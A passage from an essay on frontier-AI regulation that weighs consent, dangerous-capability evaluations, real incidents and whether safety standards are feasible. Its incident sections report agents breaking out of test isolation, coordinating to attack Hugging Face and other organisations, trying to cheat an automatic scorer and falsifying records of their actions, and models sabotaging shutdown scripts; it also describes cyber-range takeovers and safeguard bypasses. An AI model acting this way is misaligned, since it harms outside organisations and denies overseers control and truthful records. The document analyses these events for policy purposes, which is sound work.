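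A further weakness of private decisions is that the risks accumulate when several companies make them separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for AI's benefits, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Only a body with authority over all the companies can limit the total risk, because each company controls only the risk from its own models.

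Existing laws mostly let developers choose their own risk thresholds. Elected legislatures passed these laws, so the arrangement has some democratic authority. But a legislature that leaves the threshold to each developer has not said how much risk the public should bear.

Companies are sometimes stricter than governments. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Blog of the APA (2026) reports that the Pentagon denied any present intention of using AI for either purpose, and objected mainly to a private company imposing binding restrictions on the government. Companies' lack of authority to decide public questions is a stronger objection to exposing people to a global risk than to refusing a service. People cannot opt out of a global risk, whereas a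 customer who is refused a service can look elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI.

Public opinion can show whether officials are acting on concerns that people have, but it cannot replace a decision. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The signatures show that many people want a say, but not what share of the public agrees, because signatories choose themselves. Even a representative poll in favour of binding rules would be little evidence of how much delay or expense people would accept, unless pollsters asked about that.

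Elected governments also lack the consent of most of the people at risk. Only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population, elect Congress. CERN's governing council gave one vote to each of its twenty member states, so it represented more countries but still a small part of humanity. This is a serious objection to any claim that a national standard makes a global risk legitimate.

The lack of foreigners' consent is a weaker objection to the standard itself. A government does not need its neighbours' permission to stop a domestic factory from poisoning a river that flows into their country, and Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to prevent some harms abroad. Permitting the remaining pollution is harder to justify to the neighbours. Congress could likewise require American developers to reduce a risk to foreigners without the foreigners' permission,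 but it could not consent on their behalf to the remaining risk. Foreigners who would have benefited from an earlier release could also complain about the delay. An international agreement could give both groups some representation, at least through their governments.

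## What evaluations and incidents show about the danger

The arguments from cost, precaution and consent all depend on the premise that frontier models could cause severe harm. By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about this from laboratory experiments, simulated networks and real break-ins, including some that AI agents had carried out without anyone telling them to. This evidence supports the premise much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or a permanent loss of control.

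### From a test result to a disaster

A safety standard for frontier models can only remove marginal risk, which is policy researchers' term for the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that repeats a library book on anthrax adds almost none. The comparison also has to include other AI models. If anyone can already download a model with some dangerous skill, a second model with the same skill adds little.

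A dangerous-capability evaluation usually shows only that a model can do a task in a test. That result alone doesn't establish that the model would help someone do harm, or do harm itself, in the real world, where equipment fails and other people try to prevent it. Even if the model would, the harm might not be enormous.

Expected harm can be thought of as the number of attempts, times the chance that each one succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is then 0.02 a year. If a new model raises each group's chance by 40 percent and doubles the number of groups that try, the expected number rises to 0.056. An experiment that measured only the chance per attempt would find a 1.4-fold increase, though the risk had grown 2.8-fold.

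### A laboratory trial with novices

On written tests, frontier models outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two equal groups. One group could use the Internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the Internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

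Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before the trial began, in how to use AI models. Staff assessed their samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with them succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without them did. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4,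 with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that the models helped modestly, but they may have made no difference.

The benefit may have been small because the models made mistakes that a beginner has little chance of noticing. The participants' chat logs show that the models often proposed wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

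The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the Internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6 percent did. At that rate, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12 percent. They would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The pooled estimate is more sensitive, but it depends on a statistical model that combines quite different tasks.

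The trial's artificial conditions could also bias the result in either direction. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so a real novice would find the work harder. But a real attacker might spend longer than eight weeks, have some training, or use a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case. There appears to be no comparable trial of models from 2026.

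Developers have sounded more worried. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

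These statements are compatible with the trial, because failing to rule out serious help is a much weaker claim than finding it, and the trial did not rule it out either. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns a different group. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question, so a model that hardly helps an undergraduate may help an expert a lot. But experts are far fewer than novices and could already do more without AI, so the added risk depends on how many experts would want to build a weapon and what stops them now. Neither the trial nor the developers' tests measure either of these.

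### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release, runs simulations it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking complete control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

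In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of a cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference alone could be luck, but the newer version also solved a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never solved it.

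AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and three months later that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The first rate means nearly a threefold increase each year, and the second nearly a sixfold one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

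These estimates are better evidence that progress is fast than of its exact rate. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so AISI can no longer tell where the models' limits are. AISI also caps how much computing power each model may use, to keep results comparable over time, so the estimates understate what the models could do with more.

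Because the early ranges could be criticised as weakly defended, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over the network in every run they completed, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

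The simulation still differed from a real company in important ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's caveats: the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security staff were watching, one standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

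The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do, since skilled human guidance or a bigger budget would probably improve the results. But the models could do worse than this against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

In a separate evaluation, the security firm Irregular had models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, rather than a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15 to 30 percent.

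Tests with safeguards turned off resemble real conditions because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models trail the best closed ones by about four months on short hacking tasks and seven months on cyber ranges. If that gap persists, a model that could solve Zero Energy will be free to download during 2027. But it may not persist, as AISI cautioned in an earlier comparison that its results could not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

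### AI-assisted attacks on real organisations

The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which have interrupted services or compromised systems. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency found that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and AI did not let the attackers do anything ordinary hackers could not.

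So far, AI has added to the risk mainly by increasing the number of attempted attacks. That can still do a great deal of damage, because many schools, hospitals and small agencies have been safe only as long as nobody bothered to attack them. But the attackers can evidently manage with known weaknesses and conventional hacking tools, so a standard that applied only to the next frontier model might prevent few of these attacks.

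The best-known recent case is the attack in late November on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified the tools or finished its investigation. The disruption was serious but far from catastrophic. The department took several services offline but continued to pay pensions and benefits, and it found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal data (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

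The NCSC also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. This expert forecast adds little to the evidence of what models have already done.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents (models that act through software tools without a person directing each step) and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the Internet. Errors in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible.

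About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the most active was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

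METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Early news reports had said that they wanted to steal the test's answers. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

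CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach first emerged in May, and that OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It also reports that the agents had entered other outside systems.

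METR's account is unusually detailed, but it has limits. Its three investigators, one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they say were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to deter companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgements about how to write the report.

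There have been other breaches. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

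In these events, unlike in the cyber ranges, agents attacked without being instructed to, and their victims were real organisations whose security AISI had not designed. Before 2026, someone could reasonably have dismissed large-scale coordination among disobedient agents as a thought experiment.

It is less clear what the events show about other models. The agents had been given hacking tasks and had weakened safeguards, so their behaviour is better evidence about research environments than about the coding assistants customers use. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own assessment of what would have happened.

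None of the incidents caused mass harm. That is only slightly reassuring, because harmless incidents are common even where disasters are possible. If each incident had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that fifty incidents would cause none.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction probabilities as a guide to policy, have also made the most developed case for doubting that capable models lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but think people can use audits, monitoring, limited access rights and other ordinary controls to prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

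Kapoor and Narayanan also think that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so email filters and secure browsers do more good than refusals. Restricting models could also backfire, because defenders use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 reply to a critic, they point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders ended up benefiting.

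The NCSC's findings about recent attacks fit this view well, since most of the remedies it recommends are familiar. The Zero Energy result fits less well, because the simulated company already had many of the protections that experts recommend and the models still got in. Better defences may still prevail, especially with staff to respond to alarms, but a hospital cannot rebuild its network in the few months between one model and the next. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the first computer worms did, and that the transition will not be smooth.

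Their treatment of misalignment has held up less well. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue partly that a system must behave reliably in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one, so a badly behaved system would fail early. OpenAI's agents did misbehave early, in May, but the company didn't act on the signs in time. In July, the agents gained access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Early failures protect people only if someone notices them and responds, and only if the system cannot take access for itself.

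The breach is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that such problems will do visible damage long before they become catastrophic. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenges them on biology instead, which it describes as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because practical skill was a real obstacle for novices in 2025.

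Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that severe harm is possible. They mostly argue that money spent on stronger defences would achieve more than restrictions on developers. They also support transparency rules and audits, so even if they are right, developers should still have some duties.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, expresses more concern but distinguishes test results from actual harm. It finds increasing evidence of real harm from AI, including criminals' use of it in cyberattacks. On biological weapons, it says it is substantially uncertain how much models increase the real-world risk, because producing a weapon involves many practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also warns that agents leave people less opportunity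 to intervene before a failure does damage. It came out early in 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and the Zero Energy tests, so its account of cyber risk is already out of date, though its uncertainty about biological weapons still seems right.

### How strong the support is for each risk

| Risk | What models do in tests | What has happened outside tests | Support for the claim that severe harm is possible |
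|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that people direct | Take over a hardened network with no human defenders | More frequent and cheaper attacks, mostly through known weaknesses | Strong for costly disruption, moderate for a catastrophe |
| Cyberattacks that nobody directs | Plan and carry out long attacks without help | Agents broke into several organisations | Strong for break-ins, weaker for a catastrophe |
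| Biological weapons | Outperform experts on written tests; gave novices modest help at most tasks in 2025 | No comparable incidents | Moderate and very uncertain |
| Permanent loss of control | Evade isolation, coordinate and falsify records | The same behaviour spread to real systems, then ended | Weak, but no longer only theoretical |

It is unclear how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks could do. A model that can take over a company's network for $168 could plausibly contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, California's threshold, if someone used it against many companies at once or against a supplier they all depend on. No AI-assisted attack described here has come close to that amount. Defenders will also have access to similar models, though they may not have the staff to use them.

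The evidence of biological risk is weaker, but the possible harm is far greater. A pandemic could kill millions, so even a small increase in its probability would matter in a break-even calculation. A trial of current models that included people with some training would be much more useful to policymakers than another written test.

By Resnik's test, loss of control now looks more realistic, because some of the steps it would require have occurred. Agents have escaped isolation, worked together at scale and tried to conceal what they had done. In experiments published in 2025 by Palisade Research, a non-profit, some models, including OpenAI's o3, also sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. But those tests were simple and artificial, and the Hugging Face agents seem to have been trying only to get a passing score. This evidence justifies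 precautions that put little burden on developers, such as monitoring agents and securing the environments where developers test them, but it only weakly supports a measure that would delay every frontier model.

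## Can developers do what the standards ask?

A safety standard can reduce risk only if developers can comply with it or are willing to hold back a model when they can't. Some requirements are easy to meet, such as writing a test report, but others may be impossible for anyone, such as guaranteeing that a very capable agent will never act against its operator's wishes. Critics often call strict standards infeasible, and the strength of that criticism depends on what they mean by "infeasible".

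### What makes a demand feasible

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, conclude that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if he tried, and they apply this to companies and governments as well as to individuals. Feasibility requires more than bare possibility. Logic and physics allow a person with no medical training to complete a delicate brain operation, but nobody would call it feasible for him. An action can also be feasible but unlikely. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter play hockey, although he could easily go.

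On this definition, a precaution isn't infeasible just because no company is likely to take it or because it is expensive. Southwood argues in *The feasibility issue* that cost and feasibility are separate questions, since a very expensive option may still be the best one if the alternatives would cost even more. A developer that says it cannot spend three months on testing usually means that the delay would be expensive, which a cost-benefit analysis can take into account.

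Feasibility also comes in degrees. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) defends Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's distinction between hard constraints, which rule an outcome out, and soft constraints, which only make success less likely. The laws of nature are hard constraints, while money, institutions and other people's motives are soft ones. An agent's own reluctance is neither. This bears on Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Anthropic could have paused whatever its rivals did, but their behaviour made it doubtful that a pause by one company would make the world safer. Pausing was therefore feasible, but achieving its purpose might not have been.

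One objection to the definition is that some people cannot even try. In Southwood's example, the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water, though he would easily save a drowning man if he did. A chief executive might say something similar about slowing down, because the investors would replace anyone who tried. But a binding standard could remove that obstacle, since any replacement would have to obey the same law.

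The definition doesn't specify how high a chance of success counts as "reasonable". If a developer has a 95 percent chance of making any one model safe enough, most people would call the task feasible. But if failures are independent, the developer's chance of making all of 20 such models safe enough is only about 36 percent. A demand can therefore be feasible in the ordinary sense and still leave a far higher risk of catastrophe than a government would accept.

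### Whether developers can owe the impossible

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", and Brennan and Southwood defend a version on which someone ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. An opponent of strict standards could therefore argue that if nobody knows how to make a frontier model as safe as the standards require, developers have no duty to do so, and a law demanding it makes no sense.

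Most safety standards are conditional, which this argument doesn't account for. They forbid developers to release an unsafe frontier model but don't require anyone to produce a safe one, so any developer can comply by not releasing a model that is unsafe. Similarly, the man without medical training has no duty to perform the brain operation, but he must not attempt it.

If no developer can reach the required level, the standard amounts to a ban that lasts until one can. Its supporters then have to justify losing all the benefits the banned models would have brought. That is difficult for frontier models in general, but easier for a narrow class of them. For example, if a model gives serious help with a pandemic weapon, a government could reasonably forbid its release until the developer can prevent that help.

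What is feasible also changes over time. Brennan and Southwood discuss a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to a film at five, in a cinema 65 minutes away. By a quarter to six he can no longer keep his promise. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that Adams still ought to meet Brown at six, since otherwise he could escape the obligation by making it impossible to fulfil. Brennan and Southwood answer that nobody would advise him at that point to be there on time. They would tell him to phone and apologise, and he would still deserve a scolding for going to the film.

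If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model is dangerous, it is in much the same position as Adams. It can warn people and help build defences, but it can't get the weights back. A legal duty to recall them would be useless, so the duty has to apply before publication. If a model might escape or do damage during training, some duties have to apply before training begins.

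American law does not always accept impossibility as an excuse. When the Union Electric Company challenged limits on its pollution, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that states could set limits that no commercially available technology could meet, if clean air required it. In *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, the historian Ann Johnson (2016) treats the case as a landmark for technology-forcing regulation, which sets a goal that industry cannot yet reach in order to make it develop the means. The ruling shows only that a legislature may regulate this way, so whether it would be wise to do so remains a separate question.

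### What happened with car exhaust

The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required car manufacturers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years. No manufacturer had the technology to do this. Congress set limits in grams of pollutant per mile and let the companies decide how to meet them.

The car companies protested, and Henry Ford II said the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Two Key Decisions*. The law let William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), suspend the standards for one year if the companies could not meet them. He refused in 1972 because he thought the technology was "probably adequate". The companies challenged his refusal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), and the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to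 him. In April 1973 he gave them an extra year but set interim limits, according to Time.

Congress then postponed the standards twice more, as EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) records.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law, in grams per mile | Original deadline | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Postponed to 1978, then 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Postponed to 1978, then 1981 |
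| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 and postponed to 1981 |

New cars first met the amended standards in 1981. By 1994 the EPA listed the current limit for nitrogen oxides as 0.4 grams per mile. This was Congress's original target, and it took effect 18 years late. (Johnson gives 0.6 for the standard that followed the 1990 amendments.) By 2004 the limit had fallen to 0.07 grams, less than a fifth of the original target.

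The most important invention was the catalytic converter, which first appeared in 1975 and turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Firms outside the car industry, mainly catalyst manufacturers, developed much of the technology. Converters also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalyst, so car makers could not have succeeded without the oil companies. A standard that a company can't meet alone may therefore become feasible once its suppliers have a reason to help.

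Nobody knows whether the companies were right that they could not meet the original deadlines, because Congress postponed those deadlines at the industry's request. The regulator could not easily tell either. A 1969 consent decree had forbidden car makers to share research on emission controls, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the resulting shortage of information. The EPA held hearings and assessed the technology itself between 1972 and 1975. A regulator for AI would probably need similar powers, because developers know most about what their safeguards can do and have reason to understate it before a standard is set.

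### Where the comparison with cars fails

Engineers can measure how many grams of carbon monoxide a car emits per mile, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. A government could instead require developers to pass particular tests, but that would give them a reason to improve their test results rather than their models' safety. Volkswagen did this even with car emissions, programming its diesel cars to control nitrogen oxides fully only under test conditions.

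The car makers also had a promising technology to work on. Some regulators were already pushing for catalytic devices when Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, argued against them in 1969. AI developers similarly have partly effective methods against misuse and theft that they could improve. But researchers don't agree on which approach would work against a model that deceives its overseers, so a deadline might produce either a solution or a lot of work that doesn't lead to one.

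Missing a deadline would also be more dangerous with AI than it was with car exhaust. Six more years of dirty exhaust harmed many people's health, but Congress could extend the deadline without risking a sudden catastrophe. If a government set an AI standard for 2028 and let companies carry on until they met it, the danger would come in the years before they complied. The chemistry of exhaust also stayed the same while engineers worked on it, whereas each new frontier model may be more capable than the one developers had just learned to control.

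Despite these differences, technology-forcing can be useful for AI. It suits dangers that developers know how to reduce gradually, that outsiders can test for, and that will not become catastrophic before the work is finished. It is fairly well suited to improving the security of model weights, but poorly suited to obtaining a guarantee of alignment unless the law also prohibits release until somebody provides one.

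### Testing, documentation and reporting

The easiest way to show that a duty is feasible is to find a company that already meets it. In 2025, Stelling and other researchers compared a draft of the EU's code of practice with safety frameworks, model cards and other documents published by more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the measures in the code's safety and security section, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This makes it hard to argue that the code as a whole demanded things that no developer could do.

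The comparison is weaker evidence about any individual measure. A passage may describe a plan, or a milder practice than the one in the code, and the researchers did not present their findings as a judgement on legal compliance. Even if each measure is in use at some company, a single company might not be able to carry out all of them. The philosopher David Wiens, whose work Silva discusses, points out that the available resources may be enough to achieve either of two goals but not both. In the month before a release, for example, a developer might have enough specialists to test thoroughly for either biological misuse or deception, but not both.

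A large developer can relax that limit by spending more money and taking more time. The limit may be much tighter for a company with $500 million in revenue. Feasibility depends on a company's resources, so what OpenAI or Google does is poor evidence of what the smallest company covered by a law can manage.

Developers can report only the events they notice. A company can easily send a form to California within 15 days of discovering an incident, but OpenAI missed several early signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) found that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has specified what to measure. It becomes harder as the number of measures grows, because engineers face many false alarms and may still overlook a real one. A rule that penalised developers for every incident they failed to detect would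 demand far more than one that required them to monitor agents and keep usable records.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. These safeguards have improved, though none has proved unbreakable. In a report published in December 2025, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way past the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

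The improvement varied by developer and by kind of request. This variation gives some reason to think a standard is feasible, because it suggests that weaker safeguards reflect companies' effort as well as the limits of the technology. Developers with weaker safeguards could copy some of what the stronger ones do.

And needing seven hours of expert work would deter most casual users but not a determined and skilled group, particularly if someone else had already found a method and shared it. When a model runs on their own servers, developers can watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appear, so the practical aim is to make misuse slow, risky and easy to detect. Developers could comply with a law that required this, but they could meet a requirement to prevent all serious misuse only by withholding the model or removing the dangerous ability altogether.

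For open-weight models, even the modest aim is doubtful, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and use it where the developer can't see. The developer would instead have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2023, Shen and colleagues gave a similar problem as an example of unfinished research, namely how to stop people from using an openly available drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons.

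### Keeping model weights from thieves

Whether a developer can protect its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
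| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

Companies in other industries already defend themselves against the attackers at the lower levels, so a large developer could clearly meet a duty to do the same. But Nevo and colleagues thought that a company could not reach the highest level without further research and help from national-security agencies. A law that required a company alone to secure itself against every state would probably demand the impossible, but the company and its government might be able to achieve that level of protection together. The government would then have to share intelligence, vet staff or help to build secure facilities.

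Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached, because companies publish little about their security. Anthropic has been relatively open about its aims. The security measures it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were meant to stop most criminal groups, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that targeted it specifically. This target fell between RAND's second and fourth levels.

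The events of 2026 have made even the middle levels harder to reach. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. An agent inside a developer's network poses some of the same risks as a dishonest employee, but there may be thousands of agents working around the clock. A developer that wants to use agents throughout its research therefore has to protect its weights from its own models as well as from hackers, or restrict what those models can access.

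### Containment and alignment

Since July, developers have had strong reasons to improve containment, so their results are unusually good evidence of what they can do when they try. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that both companies could stop work they considered unsafe. But OpenAI could not yet keep every agent contained after it resumed, since another agent got around its network restrictions in September.

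Some of the year's failures had ordinary causes, such as misconfigured evaluations, and better checking should prevent many of them. Developers can also limit which outside systems a test environment can reach, record what agents do, and make sure they can shut a run down quickly. A law could require all this now, but it couldn't reasonably treat every escape as proof of noncompliance, since even a careful developer might not anticipate every method an agent could find.

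Alignment is harder because the developer has to change what the model tries to do. One sign of progress came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that AI agents carrying out research had mitigated ten target failures in its models. Such work could make repairs faster and cheaper. But somebody has to identify a failure before it can be a target, so the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody has found. A model may also stop misbehaving in the cases researchers check but still misbehave in others.

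Developers can meet a standard that requires them either to fix the dangerous behaviours their tests reveal or to withhold the model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a standard requires that a model have no dangerous behaviours, nobody can currently meet it with confidence for the most capable agents.

### How much the wording changes

Suppose a developer has run every test researchers know how to run on a new model and found no serious danger, but knows the tests might miss abilities that the model hides. Whether it may release the model depends on the law's exact wording.

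Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that standard, a developer might have to withhold its model because no test was good enough to justify confidence in it. In August 2024, legislators changed the requirement to a duty to take "reasonable care". Because this duty concerns conduct rather than results, a developer could comply by taking the precautions a careful company would take, even if some danger remained. The change made compliance much more feasible, but it also moved the risk of bad tests from the developer to the public.

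The bill still forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so even after the change, someone had to judge the danger. The ban in New York's original RAISE Act applied only if the developer itself had determined that the risk was unreasonable. A developer may be unable to estimate the risk reliably, and it has a reason to avoid determining that the risk is unreasonable, because doing so would trigger the ban. Our developer could probably release its model because it had found nothing to support such a determination.

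The amended act instead holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. The legislature made compliance easier largely by letting each developer decide what it had to achieve. Compliance is nearly always feasible, since a company can decline to promise anything it can't do and can revise a promise that proves too hard to keep. In our example, the release is lawful unless the company's framework requires more convincing evidence, so a company with a vague framework has more freedom than one with a demanding framework.

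Pollution law suggests a wording between these extremes. Johnson describes how the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new factories and power plants to use the "best available" technology in areas with clean air, and to meet the lowest achievable emission rate in more polluted areas. An AI law could likewise require frontier developers to match the best safeguards that any comparable company has shown to work. This would be feasible almost by definition, and would become stricter as safeguards improved. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks fall well short of the best provisions their competitors have already adopted, so most companies could improve considerably without inventing anything new.

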